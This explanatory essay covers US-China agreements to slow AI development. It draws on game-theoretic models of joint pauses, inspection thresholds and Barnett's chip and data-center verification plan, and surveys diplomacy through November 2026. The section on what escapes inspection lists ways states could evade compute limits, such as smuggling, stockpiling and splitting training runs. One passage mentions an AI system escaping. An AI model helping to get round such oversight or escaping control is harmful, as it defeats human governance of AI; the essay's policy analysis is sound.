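A state that restricts chip exports or investigates foreign companies can slow a rival's AI development, but the rival is still free to move as fast as it can. Only an agreement between the two can bind both to the same rules. No court can force a great power to keep such an agreement, so its terms have to give each state good reason to join and not to cheat.

Suppose the two bus companies come from neighboring towns and race on a road that neither town's police patrol. They agree to drive no faster than 30 miles an hour. Each company will sign only if it values a safer road more than the chance of winning the other's passengers. It will then keep to the limit only if it expects to lose by speeding, so the other company must be able to notice and speed up too before the passengers have gone.

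A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent if both states pause for 12 months and 29 percent if only the leader does. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken, but two states that pause together can continue. The probability falls to 7 percent with a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3 percent with one of 36 months. These figures again assume that the first state to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the probability with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent, because the follower still has to complete its own dangerous development.

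### How the ozone treaty attracted members

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when countries gain by joining and complying, so that no outside authority has to enforce them. One of his main examples is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept making the cheap chemicals and would still have benefited from a healthier ozone layer.

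The treaty's trade measures made this less attractive. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty and agreed to stop importing certain products that contained them.

Suppose a country saves 3 units a year by staying out of a treaty, but loses 1 unit in trade for every fifth of its trading partners that have joined. It comes out 2 ahead if one fifth have joined, and 2 behind if all have. Once more than three fifths have joined, it does better to join too, so the main task is to get enough early members. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, richer members also paid from 1990 into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

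States could copy the trade measures by refusing to sell AI chips, chipmaking machines or computing time to any state outside an agreement. This would pressure states that depend on imports, but probably China less. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, while they tried to develop their own. The two leading states would therefore need another reason to join, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

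### Catching a secret advance in time

In Gan's main example, two states agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The payoffs follow his earlier example of a country choosing between racing and waiting. In that example, survival was worth 1 and control another 4, while racing reduced the payoff by 0.8 and waiting reduced it by 0.2.

If both pause, the danger falls to 10 percent, and each expects 90 percent of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. If one secretly races and the other never responds, the cheater gets all the control and expects 80 percent of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

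| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections can change it. If inspectors catch B racing in time, A can restart its own program. B should expect A to do so, because restarting raises A's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. Restarting also cuts B's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

B therefore gains 0.7 from cheating if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. Inspections can deter a breach even if they aren't certain to detect it. But at that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a state that feared a reckless rival would want much better inspections.

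"In time" means within the *response window*, the time a state has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement. If the follower breaks it, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. In the example, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. To have a 32 percent chance of finding a breach within 12 months, inspectors need about a 3 percent chance each month. At the price Gan assumes, this inspection lowers each state's expected payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

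Inspectors have less time to find a secret program if it starts later in the pause. Neither state improves its AI during the pause, but in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months. A program that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much computing power as one that starts at the beginning, so it closes the same gap much sooner. Inspectors must therefore search harder as the pause goes on, at a higher cost.

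| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Each state's payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

In month 18.9 the payoff falls to 1.0, the same as in a race. Adequate inspections are still possible after that, but neither state would pay for them. The leader is still as far ahead as it was on the first day, so the states could not predict the problem by comparing their AI systems.

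### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

If inspections cost half as much, the states can cooperate until month 31.8. After that, too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, the states never start cooperating, because each would pay 1.72 for a gain of 1.5.

Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slower to respond. It ends in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its program, and in month 10.9 if it needs two. It also ends in month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Under this model, states therefore have a reason to limit new chips as well as training, because the window shrinks only while computing power grows.

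States can also make cooperation more valuable. If the follower agreed to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors checked that it did, Gan estimates that the danger during cooperation could fall from 10 to 6.8 percent. Each state would then gain more by complying and less by cheating, and cooperation could last until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would cancel this gain only if it raised the cost of inspections by more than 27 percent.

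Gan offers these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and he chose the cost of inspections himself. He also assumes less danger here than in the rest of his scenario. If a race carried the 80 percent danger he calculates elsewhere, a state that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

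A much safer technology would not make the agreement last either. If development at full speed carried a danger of only 25 percent, the threat to restart would be believable, but the states would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would end almost at once. If inspections cost half as much, it would last about five months.

The model also assumes that a state loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first. The breach is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a war.

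Even when the numbers make cooperation possible, both states still race if each expects the other to cheat. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both states were keeping, and repeated renewals, which could discourage cheating because a cheater would lose more future cooperation.

### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower with as much computing power as the leader does not depend on copying, so the response window at the start of the pause is 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost each state 2.35, more than the 1.5 it would gain. If monitoring cost half as much, the two states could at least begin to cooperate.

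If the states are also equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. The other state's time to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to matter. If six months of full-speed progress gives a decisive lead, no agreement can start with Gan's baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

An unequal division of power can also shorten the agreement. If the leader expected to get 55 percent of control after a race and the follower 45 percent, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and cooperation would end in month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

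These results bear on *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and research would become more open. The five-year pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example. To sustain it, the states would probably need cheap inspections, limits on new chips, or safety research that made the agreement steadily more valuable.

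### When inspections reveal too much

Gan's model counts only the money, staff and other resources that inspections use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the greater obstacle is what inspectors learn. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If no level of openness is both convincing and safe, the states will keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

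After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors needed wide access in Iraq to establish that it had no banned weapons, but this access could also reveal how the government protected itself. In 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

AI inspections would create a similar problem. An inspector who counts the chips in a military data center also learns where it is and how much computing power the army has. One who examines a training run closely enough to know its purpose may learn how to repeat it. In Gan's model, this would speed up copying and shorten the response window, so better inspections could undo part of their own benefit.

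States can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors stayed outside the gates of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Inspectors could similarly count chips leaving a factory without seeing how the factory made them.

### What inspectors could check

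*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how states could enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to frontier AI development. His plan builds on a draft agreement from 2025 and identifies three main things to check.

- **New chips.** Only a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and make sure it went to a monitored data center. Barnett thinks this is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.
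- **Data centers.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and are difficult to hide. States would move every group of chips above a certain size into monitored sites.
- **Large training runs.** Monitoring equipment would check what the chips were doing. Training a frontier model can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, whereas a few chips are enough to run the finished model for customers. Ideally, the equipment could tell these uses apart without revealing the details of either.

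If neither state trusted the equipment, each could let inspectors see every task its chips performed. As a last resort, each could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be easy to understand, but it would make the agreement far more expensive by stopping AI services that customers already use.

### What would escape inspection

Smuggled chips may not appear in any official record. A government that expects a treaty could also stockpile chips before it takes effect, or refuse to open military sites to inspectors. Even an honest state has the problem of convincing its rival that it has no hidden data centers.

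A developer might also divide one large training run among many small groups of chips, each below the limit. States could respond by lowering the limit or looking for unusual internet traffic between sites, but both would mean watching more people more closely.

Better methods are a harder problem. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 3,700 in three years at the slow rate, or about 28 in two years at the fast rate. This range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how long a limit based on computing power would work.

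Barnett therefore expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some limits on research. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier today, so their disappearance into a secret program might attract attention. But researchers can move to a country that refuses inspections, and tracking them would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

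A finished model is the hardest thing to control. The largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, which an ordinary hard drive can hold. A state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that states should reach an agreement before anyone trains such a model, when they only have to monitor the large data centers needed for training.

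Plan A pauses AI development much later, when AI has reached the level of top experts. States would then have to worry about existing models as well as new ones. Inspectors in Gan's model only have to detect new development, so his figures are probably too optimistic for a pause that starts this late.

### Treaties on other subjects

States can more easily agree on matters that require less inspection, but these agreements usually do less to slow a race.

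| Subject of the treaty | What the parties need to check | Effect on the incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Chips, data centers, large training runs and some research | Could remove most of it |
| Safety standards | Tests and safety work on each model | Small, unless the standard delays development |
| Incident warnings | Whether a state reports serious accidents | No direct effect |
| Military uses | How armed forces make decisions | Small |

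A treaty on safety standards might require both states to test new models for dangerous abilities. If it also required them to stop development whenever a model failed, it would bring them closer to a common rule. Each state would still gain by developing AI faster if the treaty required only the tests.

In Gan's scenario, sharing safety research makes a pause by the leader much more effective, but it does little if both states keep racing at full speed. In that case, if the danger lasts until both finish, sharing lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent.

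States can agree most easily to warn each other about incidents. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but does not limit the number of reactors. A similar agreement for AI could keep a state from mistaking an escaped system for a deliberate attack. Reports of real accidents could also persuade a government that the danger is greater than it thought, which matters if the race is a stag hunt. However, a state may hide an accident that would reveal a secret program, and other states may never find out.

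A treaty on military uses might require a person to approve every attack. Inspectors would find this very hard to check, because an army could switch from human approval to automatic firing with a software update. The treaty could make accidental wars less likely and reduce the military value of very fast AI, but it would not stop a state from building more capable systems.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

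No agreement between the United States and China limits how fast either may develop AI. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They made the plan more specific when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of outcomes, which includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication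 as soon as possible.

The American text is almost the same, but it uses Trump's preferred term in calling the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. China scheduled the next exchange for November, and the White House said it would take place by then. Neither text mentions training, computing power or inspections.

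In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) shows that they were still setting up the incident channel at that time.

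Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole U.S.-China relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control (Reuters, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026).

The next day Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. These could eventually range from shared tests to a limit on training. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

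On November 20, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The governments have not explained how they would monitor the agreement or decided what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

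The American government still treats AI development as a race despite these understandings. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American developers needed to keep their lead. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in data centers in other countries. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said that China was prepared to answer further restrictions with restrictions of its own.

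Trump also said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He might still accept a deal with China alone, since the joint guardrails would involve only the two countries. But a formal American treaty needs approval from two thirds of the Senate, and his party lost control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections. He could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily. China would have to consider that risk before accepting a pause of several years.

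### Agreements among many states

The most prominent treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. China did not help draft it.

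Parties to the convention must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess its risks and give people ways to complain about harm. The convention excludes national defense and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A state could therefore comply with the convention while its developers or armed forces raced to build a more capable model.

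The United Nations includes both leading AI powers, but its work on AI has not produced a limit on the speed of development either. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a United States proposal on safe and trustworthy AI. That July it adopted a Chinese proposal to help poorer countries develop and use AI. Neither resolution is legally binding.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and neither body covers military AI. A respected panel could still make an agreement easier by giving rival governments the same estimate of the danger. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

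Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, and they have not produced one. Even a complete ban would leave states free to develop the AI models these weapons use.

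Other declarations on military AI are voluntary. The United States launched one in 2023 that asks armed forces to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a plan for responsible military use of AI, again without China. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the next summit, in Spain.
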